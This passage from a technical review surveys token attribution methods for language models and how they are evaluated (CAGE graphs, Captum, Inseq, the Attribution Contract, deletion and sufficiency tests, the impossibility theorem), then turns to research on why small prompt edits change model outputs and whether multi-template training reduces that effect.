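The researchers tested the scores on six models with up to 4 billion parameters and two datasets. They blanked out the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the correct next token's log-probability fell. In 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the best of their scores significantly outperformed the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input. The gains were modest. On one dataset, Llama-3.2 1B scored 1.32 with Fisher Scope, 1.28 with gradient times input and 0.26 with random scores. Comparing the best of three new scores with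 the better of two old ones also slightly favors the new ones. The tests didn't include AttnLRP.

### Tracing influence through the completion

In a long completion, much of the prompt's influence is indirect. A model that writes out its reasoning may base its answer mainly on its own earlier steps, and those steps may depend on parts of the prompt that have little direct effect on the answer. Adding up only the direct scores leaves out this indirect influence.

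Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that passes the influence back through the earlier steps. It can use scores from gradients or from deletions:

1. For each generated token or sentence, score everything before it, including the text the model has already written.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that they add up to 1. These are the links of the graph.
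3. Multiply the links along every path from the output to the prompt, and add up the paths that lead to each part of the prompt.

If $A$ is the table of links, the total influence is $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose a prompt reads "A ticket costs \$8. Ana buys three and pays with \$30. How much change does she get?" The model writes "Three tickets cost \$24" and then "The change is \$6". The weights below are invented, and we ignore the question itself.

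| Influence on | "A ticket costs \$8" | "Ana buys three and pays with \$30" | "Three tickets cost \$24" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three tickets cost \$24" | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| "The change is \$6", direct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "The change is \$6", total | 0.4 | 0.6 | |

The ticket price has a direct influence of 0.1 on the answer and an indirect influence of $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ through the intermediate step, for a total of 0.4.

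Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They added irrelevant sentences to math problems and measured coverage, the share of the necessary sentences that received roughly equal attribution. CAGE raised coverage by 40% on average and by up to 134%. The gain depended on the scores used to build the graph. Coverage rose from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44 with sentence deletion, but with integrated gradients it rose on two models and fell slightly on the other two.

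The coverage measure assumes every necessary sentence matters about equally, so it favors methods that spread attribution evenly. A second test avoids this assumption by removing sentences in order of score and measuring how quickly the original completion becomes less likely. CAGE improved on the direct scores in all 80 reported comparisons, by an average of 16% on the math problems and 11% on two other datasets.

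The drawback of setting negative scores to zero is that the graph no longer shows sentences that made the answer less likely. But Walker and Ewetz report that keeping negative scores made the results worse, since positive and negative influences can cancel out or grow along a path.

### Captum and Inseq

Two open-source Python libraries provide many of these methods. Captum has integrated gradients and the leave-one-out method described earlier. Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* explains that its gradient tool scores the log-probability of each generated token and of the whole completion. Captum demonstrates the tool on the earlier description of Dave, which calls him a lawyer living in Palm Coast, Florida, and leaves the model to list his hobbies. For the completion "playing golf, hiking, and cooking", the highest-scoring token was "lives". The scores alone can't show whether this surprising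 result reflects the model or the method.

Captum's deletion methods can treat a phrase such as "Palm Coast" as one unit and replace it with a chosen alternative. Using "Palm Coast" instead of "Seattle" made golf more likely and hiking less likely. In the demonstration, the gradient tool accepts only single tokens and supports only integrated gradients. A later version, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, added two more gradient methods.

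Inseq (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) focuses on generated text and takes many of its methods from Captum. It generates a completion, or accepts one from the tester, and scores how much the prompt tokens and earlier completion tokens influenced each token in the completion. It can combine the scores of word fragments into scores for whole words. It can also explain why a model wrote one output instead of another, such as "he" instead of "she".

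In one example, a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with "zijn" ("his") instead of "haar" ("her"). The English word "teacher" had a score of 0.03 for "zijn", while "leraar", the Dutch word for a male teacher, which the model had just written, had 0.13. When Sarti and colleagues replaced "leraar" with a gender-neutral word, "haar" became more likely. This supports the explanation suggested by the map, that the model's earlier choice of noun contributed to the wrong pronoun.

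### What a gradient can't replace

Outside testers can't calculate gradients for closed models, and an open model used as a stand-in may depend on different words.

Integrated-gradients scores also depend on the baseline. In the one-variable example, starting the path at 1 instead of 0 changes the attribution from 1 to 0, because the function is flat from 1 to 2. Both results are correct, because each measures the change in output from its own baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an embedding of all zeros, partly because unimportant words tend to have small embeddings after training. However, no real token has that embedding, so the path passes through inputs that never occurred in training. Walker and Ewetz start from the embedding of the end-of-text token.

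In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) can use a masked prompt as a more natural baseline, because diffusion language models start with masked text and fill it in over several steps. The token scores then add up to the effect of revealing the prompt.

The most basic limitation of a gradient is that it describes the effect of a tiny change in an embedding, while a real edit replaces one token with another. For example, with $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, extrapolating from the slope at $x = 0.9$ gives a rise of 2.1 at $x = 3$, but the actual rise is 0.1. Some edits can't be expressed as a change to the original embedding at all, such as a typo that splits one token into three.

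This may be one reason the evidence on gradient times input is inconsistent. Achtibat and colleagues found it barely better than chance on LLaMA 2, while Jacobian Scopes found it far better than chance on the smaller models. The two studies also used different tasks and measures, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

A sensible compromise is to use gradients to choose candidate tokens and real edits to check them. For a 1,000-token prompt, a tester could score every token with one backward pass and then delete only the 20 highest-scoring tokens, one at a time. This takes about 20 evaluations instead of 1,000, but it will miss any important token whose gradient is close to zero.

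## What does an attribution map explain, and how can it be checked?

Two methods can give different attribution maps for the same completion without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that nobody can interpret a token's score without knowing five choices behind it. Nguyen calls a full set of these choices an Attribution Contract.

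| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| The score | The output's raw score (logit), log-probability or probability |
| What is held fixed | Nothing, or the words the model has already written |
| The target output | One token, or a whole completion |
| The generation process | One token at a time from left to right, or masked text filled in over several steps |
| Which tokens may receive credit | The prompt alone, or the prompt and the model's earlier words |

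Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and a tester wants to know why it wrote "noir". If all the earlier tokens can receive credit, much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make a masculine adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit and the French words are held fixed, most of it goes to "black". Both maps are correct. The first explains how the model predicted the next word from everything before it, and the second explains what the prompt contributed at that step.

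When the French words are held fixed, the model still reads them, but the attribution method varies only the prompt. This misses some of the prompt's influence. For example, the word "dog" led to "chien", which is why the adjective is "noir" and not the feminine "noire", but the method doesn't credit "dog" for that if "chien" is held fixed. The attribution graphs described earlier are one way to include this indirect influence.

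Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for mistaking credit given to the model's own words for an answer about the prompt. For example, a developer finds an invented fact in a summary, and the map gives most of the credit to the summary's earlier words. The developer might conclude that the source document played no part. Testing that requires holding the earlier words fixed and scoring only the document. The result affects whether the developer should change how the model generates text or fix a misleading passage in the document.

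### How much the choices change the map

Nguyen used integrated gradients to test the choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset and answers of up to 16 tokens. When all tokens could receive credit, 29% went to the model's own earlier words, 25% to the question, and 10% to the system prompt, which contains general instructions. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens that mark the parts of a chat, especially the first one, which tends to absorb attention even though it carries no content.

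Holding the generated words fixed also changed how the prompt tokens ranked by score. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63, and about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed.

Changing the score had a similar effect, even though the target token stayed the same:

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap in the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
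| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because a higher probability always means a higher log-probability. The result comes from how integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path. The gradient of a probability $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of its logarithm, so the probability's gradients add little to the sum early in the path, where $p$ is small.

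Suppose the path has two points, with $p = 0.01$ at the first and $p = 0.5$ at the second. If token A contributes 3 and then 1 to the log-probability, and token B contributes 1 and then 2, A ranks higher, with a total of 4 against B's 3. For the probability, each contribution is multiplied by $p$, so A's total is $0.03 + 0.5 = 0.53$ and B's is $0.01 + 1 = 1.01$, which ranks B higher.

Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, because if deleting one word lowers the probability more than deleting another, it also lowers the log-probability more. Using logits can still rank the words differently, since a deletion may lower the raw scores of all answers by the same amount and leave their probabilities unchanged.

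### When the scores don't add up

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so its output can jump when the model switches between subnetworks, or experts, on the path from the baseline to the real input. Integrated gradients misses these jumps because it only adds up slopes along the path. For example, let $f(x) = x$ below 1 and $f(x) = x + 1$ from 1 upward. Between 0 and 2 the output rises by 3, but the slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so integrated gradients accounts for only 2. Using more points along the path doesn't recover the missing 1.

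Nguyen measured this error on 60 of the questions, as a share of the total change in output. When the model chose its experts again at each point, the median error was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen fixed the experts to those chosen for the real input, the median fell to 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200, so expert switching caused much of the error. But with the experts fixed, the map no longer explains any effect a token has by changing which experts the model uses.

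For comparison, Nguyen tested a masked diffusion model, which fills in words in an order determined during generation. With this model, the error generally fell as the number of points rose, from 26% with 128 points to 18% with 256 in one version. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the generation process caused the difference in results.

### Deletion and insertion tests

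A map's scores can rank the tokens usefully even if they don't add up to the right total. To check the ranking, researchers test its faithfulness, or how well it reflects what the output depends on. In a deletion test, they remove tokens from the highest score to the lowest and measure the probability of the original completion after each removal. If the map is faithful, the probability falls quickly. An insertion test starts with the tokens removed and puts them back in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

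In the earlier example of translating "cat" into French, the probability of "le chat" was 0.45. Suppose one attribution map ranks "cat" first, "French" second and "Please" third, and another reverses that order. The figures for multiple deletions are invented.

| Order of removal | After one word | After two | After three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cat", "French", "Please" | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
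| "Please", "French", "cat" | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.19 |

The lower average shows that the first order is better.

On the mixture-of-experts model, Nguyen's rankings beat random orders for 91% of the target tokens in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test, compared with about half expected for uninformative rankings. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with success (−0.26 and −0.22), so a tester can't use it to judge whether a ranking is good.

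To test an attribution map, Nguyen recommends editing only the tokens that could receive credit and measuring the same score that the map explains. For a map of a whole completion, the tester should re-score the original completion rather than generate a new one, because the map explains the original's score.

Shilpika and colleagues also describe a sufficiency test, which keeps only the highest-scoring tokens and checks whether they produce nearly the same score. Sufficiency and deletion tests can give opposite results when several sentences state the same fact, because any one of them is enough to produce the score, but deleting only one barely changes it.

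### The problem of unnatural text

The main objection to these tests is that deletion produces text unlike the text the model was trained on. After a few deletions, "Which is a renewable resource, trees or aluminum?" might become "Which a resource, or aluminum?" The probability of "trees" may then fall because the sentence is ungrammatical rather than because the missing words mattered. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) raises this objection to the common practices of removing words or replacing them with fixed values.

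*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts a test as valid only if the model was trained on the kind of edit the test uses, such as replacing a word with a mask. Most deletion tests on ordinary language models would fail this requirement, and so would leave-one-out. The objection matters less if the tester plans to shorten the prompt, because the shortened text is then the real input, however odd it looks.

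Another response is to compare the map with random choices, which damage the text by a similar amount. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the highest-scoring 20% of tokens and measure how much of the original prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{edited}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{original}) - s(\text{empty})},$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its original answer. They then keep 50 random sets of the same size and report the win rate, the share of random sets that the map beats.

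They also edit the text in two ways, either deleting the other tokens or replacing them with tokens from unrelated examples, which preserves the length. In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an empty review 0.50. With the same map, deleting every word except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a probability of 0.72 and a retention of 79%, while replacing the other words with random ones, as in "gorgeous a seductive an", gives 0.61 and 39%.

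Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients on four tasks and seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, for 56 combinations of method, task and model. With deletion, the map had a win rate below 50% in 18 combinations, 14 of which used gradients. Half of the 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, where chance may explain some of the shortfall, and the lowest was 29.5%. In the failures the paper describes, gradients gave high scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

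The choice of edit could reverse a comparison between methods. The table shows win rates for Llama 3.2 on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

| Method | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86% | 43% |
| Gradient | 84% | 83% |

In the most extreme case, deleting tokens slightly favored attention, while replacing them strongly favored gradients. Changing the type of edit moved the win rate across the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of the 28 combinations that used attention.

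The results also depended on the prompt template. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, attention's win rate ranged from 43% to 73% across five templates. Attention beat gradients by 11 points with one template and lost by 12 with another.

On three models, Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between a map's win rate and its overlap with the words human annotators had marked as important, so human judgments could not replace these tests. A map can look sensible because it highlights the words a person would use, even if the model used different words.

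Soft masking is a gentler edit, but it still needs a random comparison. The tester keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score and sets the embeddings of the rest to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this favors methods that give high scores to many tokens, because more of the text survives. On long film reviews, random attributions kept 80 words on average and scored 0.13 for sufficiency, while four gradient methods kept about 20 words and scored 0.09.

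Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words on average. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.47 to 0.33 without changing their order. After this correction, every method beat random scores on average sufficiency across five datasets. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the edited embeddings may still differ from those of natural text.

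### The impossibility theorem

Some limits apply however carefully a tester chooses the edits. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved such a limit for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Completeness is the adding-up property described earlier. Linearity means that if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

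The proof relies on the fact that very different models can have identical scores. Take a single feature with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2, and compare two models:

- Model A is $f(x) = x/2$.
- Model B is $f(x) = x$ up to 1.5 and $f(x) = 3 - x$ after that.

Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x = 2$, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But a small increase in $x$ raises the output of Model A and lowers the output of Model B. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which will happen.

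In general, suppose a person uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question about how the model responds to changes in a feature near its current value. Let sensitivity be the chance of correctly answering "yes" and specificity the chance of correctly answering "no", each taken for the model on which the person does worst. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both, so no rule based only on the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

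The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the question is about. The set of possible models must also include functions that, like Model B, behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition.

The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the scores are useless for every model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables but not on images. None of the experiments used language models. The result is formally stated for continuous features, but Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete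 features with more than a few values.

The theorem leaves several approaches standing. The plain gradient correctly shows whether the output responds to a change, provided the change is small enough. If the model is linear, most methods describe it correctly. And a tester can always try the changes directly. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

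$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials are enough for a 92% chance. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 trials for ten features.

Leave-one-out is a direct trial of this kind, and it correctly measures one narrow thing, the effect of deleting a particular token. The theorem doesn't apply to it because its scores don't have to add up. Nguyen points out that the theorem also doesn't apply to integrated gradients on mixture-of-experts models, because the method isn't complete there. A method can still be unreliable when the theorem doesn't apply to it.

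### Which method does best?

No method wins consistently in recent comparisons, and many of these comparisons come from researchers introducing their own method. Huang and Chan compared eight methods with random scores on Llama and Mistral models. Their own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average in a test that removes important words. In the same test, random scores beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. No method clearly won on sufficiency, and most methods beat random scores only when more than half the words remained.

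In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in a long, unrelated text and asked the model to repeat the password. They counted the system prompt, the sentence with the password and the question as relevant, and measured what share of the total attribution score these parts received.

| Method | Llama 2, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2, 4,000 tokens | Mistral, 1,000 tokens | Mistral, 10,000 tokens |
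|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient length | 11.5% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient times input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AT2, a linear method | 21.2% | 6.6% | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 41.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 15.4% |

Even the last method, which Zhang and colleagues developed, gave most of the score to irrelevant text. But this measure may make the maps look worse than they are, because tiny scores on thousands of irrelevant tokens add up. In the 10,000-token test, AT2 scored the average relevant token about eight times as high as the average irrelevant one, and Attention Bias Optimization scored it about 25 times as high. Ranking the tokens by score could therefore still be useful.

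Attention Bias Optimization adjusts how much attention the model pays to each token and searches for the smallest increases that make the answer more likely. A high score therefore means that more attention to the token would make the answer more likely, but the model may not have relied on that token originally. In one math problem, the model overlooked the word "remaining" and got the wrong answer, and increasing the attention to that word corrected it.

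*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared three methods on 60 model failures by editing the tokens each method scored highly. AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the relevance propagation methods described earlier, both led to a fix for every failure, while the plain gradient did not for some. This agrees with the earlier results on LLaMA 2.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) combined attention, masking and the curvature of the output, and reported that this beat nine other methods on four models. That result is hard to accept as published. Their main alignment measure is the share of credit on relevant text minus the share on irrelevant text. Their method's scores are never negative and add up to 1, so the measure can't exceed 1. They report values from 4.25 to 5.10, so they must have computed a different measure from the one they define.

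### Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens

Prompt compression, which shortens a prompt to save money and time, is also a sufficiency test. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) scored the tokens in each prompt, kept the top 80%, 60% or 50% in their original order, and sent the result to a language model. As controls, it kept random tokens or the lowest-scoring ones. The table shows results for OpenAI's o3-mini, using a scoring method called GlobEnc. With the full prompt, o3-mini's accuracy was about 96% on both tasks.

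| Task and share kept | Highest-scoring tokens | Random tokens | Lowest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 80% | 95.6% | 95.1% | 91.4% |
| Film reviews, 50% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 62.6% |
| School math, 80% | 72.4% | 37.3% | 4.0% |
| School math, 50% | 33.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The film reviews show why the controls are necessary. Models reached 93% accuracy with half the tokens, chosen by score, but random tokens did nearly as well, so the 93% alone is not strong evidence for the scores. Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models saw these reviews and their labels in training. A simpler explanation is that a review usually expresses its opinion many times, so a random half still conveys it. In math problems, almost every number matters, and removing even the lowest-scoring fifth of the tokens lowered accuracy by 24 points.

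The best scoring method also depended on the task. A second method, DecompX, did better than GlobEnc on math, with 53.3% accuracy from half the tokens. On the reviews, its highest-scoring half gave 64.1% accuracy, which was worse than a random half (89.3%) and even its lowest-scoring half (69.6%).

But the scores came from BERT, a much smaller model, not from the models that answered. A good result therefore shows that BERT identified words that carry useful information, but not that o3-mini relied on those words when it had the full prompt. The poor result for DecompX on reviews may also reflect a difference between the two models.

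Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with questions about long documents. After they removed the lowest-scoring half of the tokens, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was between 77% and 82% with all six scoring methods, compared with 46% when every token had the same score. The methods' results differed widely only when very little text was left. With 5% of the tokens left, accuracy was 51% for Attention Bias Optimization, 36% for AT2 and 10% for gradient length.

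## Why do small edits change the output, and what reduces the effect?

A model turns each prompt into lists of numbers, and these differ even when two prompts have the same meaning. Two papers from 2026 try to explain why that difference affects the output. Liu and Chu measure the distance between the model's internal states for the two prompts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measures how the joint effects of words change when the template around them changes.

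### A bound on the change

A language model processes a prompt in layers. After each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and it predicts the next token from the final state at the last position. Let $h_0$ be the state at that position for one prompt and $h_1$ the state for a rewording, both taken after the same layer. If the difference $\Delta h = h_1 - h_0$ is small, the gradient gives the change in the log-probability of a token $y$:

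$$\log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \approx g \cdot \Delta h, \qquad g = \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0).$$

The dot product equals $\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A cosine is never above 1 or below −1, so

$$\left| \log p(y \mid h_1) - \log p(y \mid h_0) \right| \lesssim \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert.$$

The output can therefore change a lot only if it is very sensitive to the state or the two states are far apart. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are a distance of 5 apart, the log-probability can change by at most about 0.5.

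Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series, mostly on multiple-choice questions in 12 templates. In Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this growth, so the bound rose through the layers, as it did in every model and on every dataset they tested.

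They contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together in the first three of its four stages. They argue that language models don't cluster equivalent prompts this way, so a model has to learn each wording separately and may not learn them all equally well. But the classifier moved the pictures apart again in its fourth stage, just before classifying them.

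### Which edits move the state furthest?

Liu and Chu used the same distance to rank edits, changing one to three words or characters at a time. Typos usually moved the state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by replacing words with equivalents chosen by GPT-5.4. Liu and Chu think this is because a typo breaks a word into different tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. The ranking is consistent with Brittlebench, where typos reduced accuracy more than paraphrases did.

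Moving the answer instruction from the end of the prompt to the beginning always had a larger effect than adding or dropping a word near the end. The effect of a synonym's position was less consistent. In the two smaller Qwen1.5 models, a synonym in the second half of the template moved the state further than one in the first half, but in the 4-billion-parameter model the opposite was true. This reversal did not occur among the GPT-2 or Pythia models.

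According to the main text, shifting tokens out of position moves the state further than swapping in a synonym. The appendix reports the opposite for every model, so this comparison is unusable.

### Does the distance explain the sensitivity?

The output may change little even when the bound is high. Suppose the gradient is $(0.1, 0)$ and the two states differ by $(0, 70)$. The bound is 7, but the estimated change is zero because the states differ only in a direction where the gradient is zero. Liu and Chu find that models with a higher average bound tend to have a higher PromptSensiScore, but only within a series, and each series has only two or three models.

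The bound also relies on a linear approximation that works for small differences, so at a distance of 70 the real change could exceed the bound. The paper acknowledges that the approximation may introduce errors and lists adding second-order terms as future work.

The growing distance has two less interesting explanations. One is that many of the templates end with the same word, "Answer:", so the states at the last position start out almost identical. The distance then has to grow as attention brings in information from the earlier tokens, which differ.

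The other possibility is that the vectors may get longer, which increases the distance between them even if the angle stays the same. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports that Qwen3-8B's final states under different templates were 34 apart, although their cosine similarity was 0.995, meaning they pointed in almost the same direction. Two vectors with that similarity are 0.1 apart if each has length 1 and 34 apart if each has length 340. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1, so only their directions counted. They can't have done the same for the language models, because those distances exceed 2, the maximum between two vectors of length 1.

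But longer vectors can't explain why the bound rises. If a layer only doubled every number in the state, the distance would double and the gradient would halve, so their product would stay the same. The identical endings may explain part of the rise, since they make the product start near zero.

### Removing the distance

To test whether the distance causes the sensitivity, Liu and Chu ran the model on one prompt up to a chosen layer, overwrote its state with the state from a rewording, and let the model continue. They then compared the output with the rewording's own output. The table shows the average difference in the correct answer's log-probability for Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge. The last column converts this difference into a ratio of probabilities.

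| Where they overwrote the state | Difference in log-probability | Ratio of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 12.1 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference between the two outputs fell in all 11 models on all four multiple-choice datasets, and it fell further when the state was overwritten at a later layer. Liu and Chu conclude that the distance causes the sensitivity. But overwriting the state replaces all the information in it, so the test can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of what the state contains. Some reduction would also be expected in any model, because the state after the last layer alone determines the prediction, and overwriting it there would make the two outputs identical.

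A more informative test is to train a model to give equivalent prompts similar states and see whether its answers become more stable. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis, tries this on two small models. It measures how much more similar the states for a question's rewordings are to each other than to the states for other questions. This measure was 0.21 and 0.08 with the original version of the training method, and a new version raised it to 0.61 on both models. The answers became no more stable, and one model's score fell by 4.4 points. The measure compares directions, not distances, so the experiment doesn't test the bound directly. Still, the result counts against the idea that clustering equivalent prompts is enough to make a model robust.

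Liu and Chu tested 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters each, so the pattern could be different in the much larger models that most people use.

### Do templates matter more than questions?

Liu and Chu also fitted a regression that predicts a token's raw score from the template and the question. In every model except the two smaller GPT-2s, the template explained far more of the variance than the question did, a result they call counterintuitive.

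Changing the template can change the raw scores of the options without changing the model's answer. For example, if one template gives options A and B raw scores of 10 and 8, and another gives them 4 and 2, A's score differs by 6, but A still leads by 2, so the relative probability of the two answers is the same. Several of the 12 templates end after the last option without asking for a letter, which could easily lower the raw scores of all the letters together.

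The thesis compared the best and worst templates on 11 test datasets. The gap in answer quality between them was 54% smaller on average when they were chosen for the dataset as a whole than when they were chosen for each question and the gaps were averaged. This is because the template that works best for one question may work badly for another. On most datasets, then, a developer can't solve the problem by avoiding one bad template. The exception was HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which a few templates did badly on nearly every question.

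### How interactions change with the template

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* calculates the interactions, or joint effects, among the words of a question and its answer options, once for each template. It keeps those that are at least about a tenth as large as the largest one under either template. If an interaction has the value $I$ under one template and $I'$ under the other, its instability is

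$$\frac{|I - I'|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|I| + |I'|\right)}.$$

The model's sensitivity score is an average over interactions, template pairs and questions. An interaction scores 0 if it doesn't change, 0.67 if it doubles, and the maximum of 2 if it reverses sign.

In the question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only slightly when the template changed, from 0.624 to 0.608. The interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed sign, from 0.518 to −0.059, so it scored 2. A change to −0.518 would also have scored 2, although it is a much larger reversal.

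The researchers tested 50 open models with five templates that differed only in capitals, colons and the punctuation after the option letters. Scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is high. A model would get that score if every interaction were about 4.5 times as large under one template as under the other. When the model's answer changed, about half of the interactions changed sign, and only 3% to 7% kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

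A sign reversal in an interaction shows only that the model's outputs on the masked versions of the question changed, because any function can be split exactly into interactions. It doesn't show that a step in the model's computation reversed, although the paper treats it as evidence that the model's internal logic is unstable.

Interactions among many words also magnify small changes in the output scores. If changing the template shifts each score independently by a similar amount, an interaction between two words shifts by about 2 times that amount, and an interaction among nine words shifts by about 23 times that amount. This could be why the researchers found that interactions among many words were the least stable.

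### Four factors that lower the score

The paper identifies four factors that go with lower sensitivity. The table gives an example of three of them.

| Factor | Models compared | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to follow instructions | Llama-3-8B, before and after | 1.66 | 1.47 |
| Larger size | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 0.5 and 72 billion parameters | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| A dense network instead of a mixture of experts | Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-4B, both instruction-trained | 1.58 | 1.48 |

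Size helped less in some series. OLMo-2 scored 1.63 with 7 billion parameters and 1.62 with 32 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, the researchers suggest that changing the template can send the same question to different subnetworks. They compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, with Qwen3-4B, which uses 4 billion, so the comparison partly controls for size.

The fourth factor is putting worked examples in the prompt. For most models, the first example lowered the score the most, and the second and third lowered it by less. However, only the prompts with examples included an instruction to choose the best answer and give just its letter, so that instruction may account for some of the improvement.

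The two explanations conflict on which models are more sensitive. The paper also measured the distance between final states under different templates for 15 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-trained version. In six pairs, the instruction-trained version had the larger distance, which suggests more sensitivity, but in five of those six it also had the lower interaction score, which suggests less.

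### Training on varied templates

The most direct remedy is to train a model on several wordings of each task. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on 11 datasets with new kinds of task. They scored each output from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the reference answer.

Training on several templates, with one template per batch, helped the two small models. On the worst template for each test dataset, Llama-3.2-1B's average score rose from 0.210 with single-template training to 0.363, and Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 0.308 to 0.449. Training for longer on single templates did not raise the scores as much.

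The benefit was less reliable for larger models. On Llama-3.1-8B, several multi-template methods significantly lowered the worst-template score. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained large, at 40% to 57% of the model's performance.

Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested two more elaborate methods, which rarely did better than varied templates alone. PPCL penalizes the model when different wordings lead to different output probabilities. It made the two Llama models' outputs agree more closely on the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. CoIN rewards the model for giving a question's different wordings similar internal states. It made those states more similar when the correct answer followed the prompt, as it does in training, but had little effect when the prompt appeared alone, as it does when someone uses the model.

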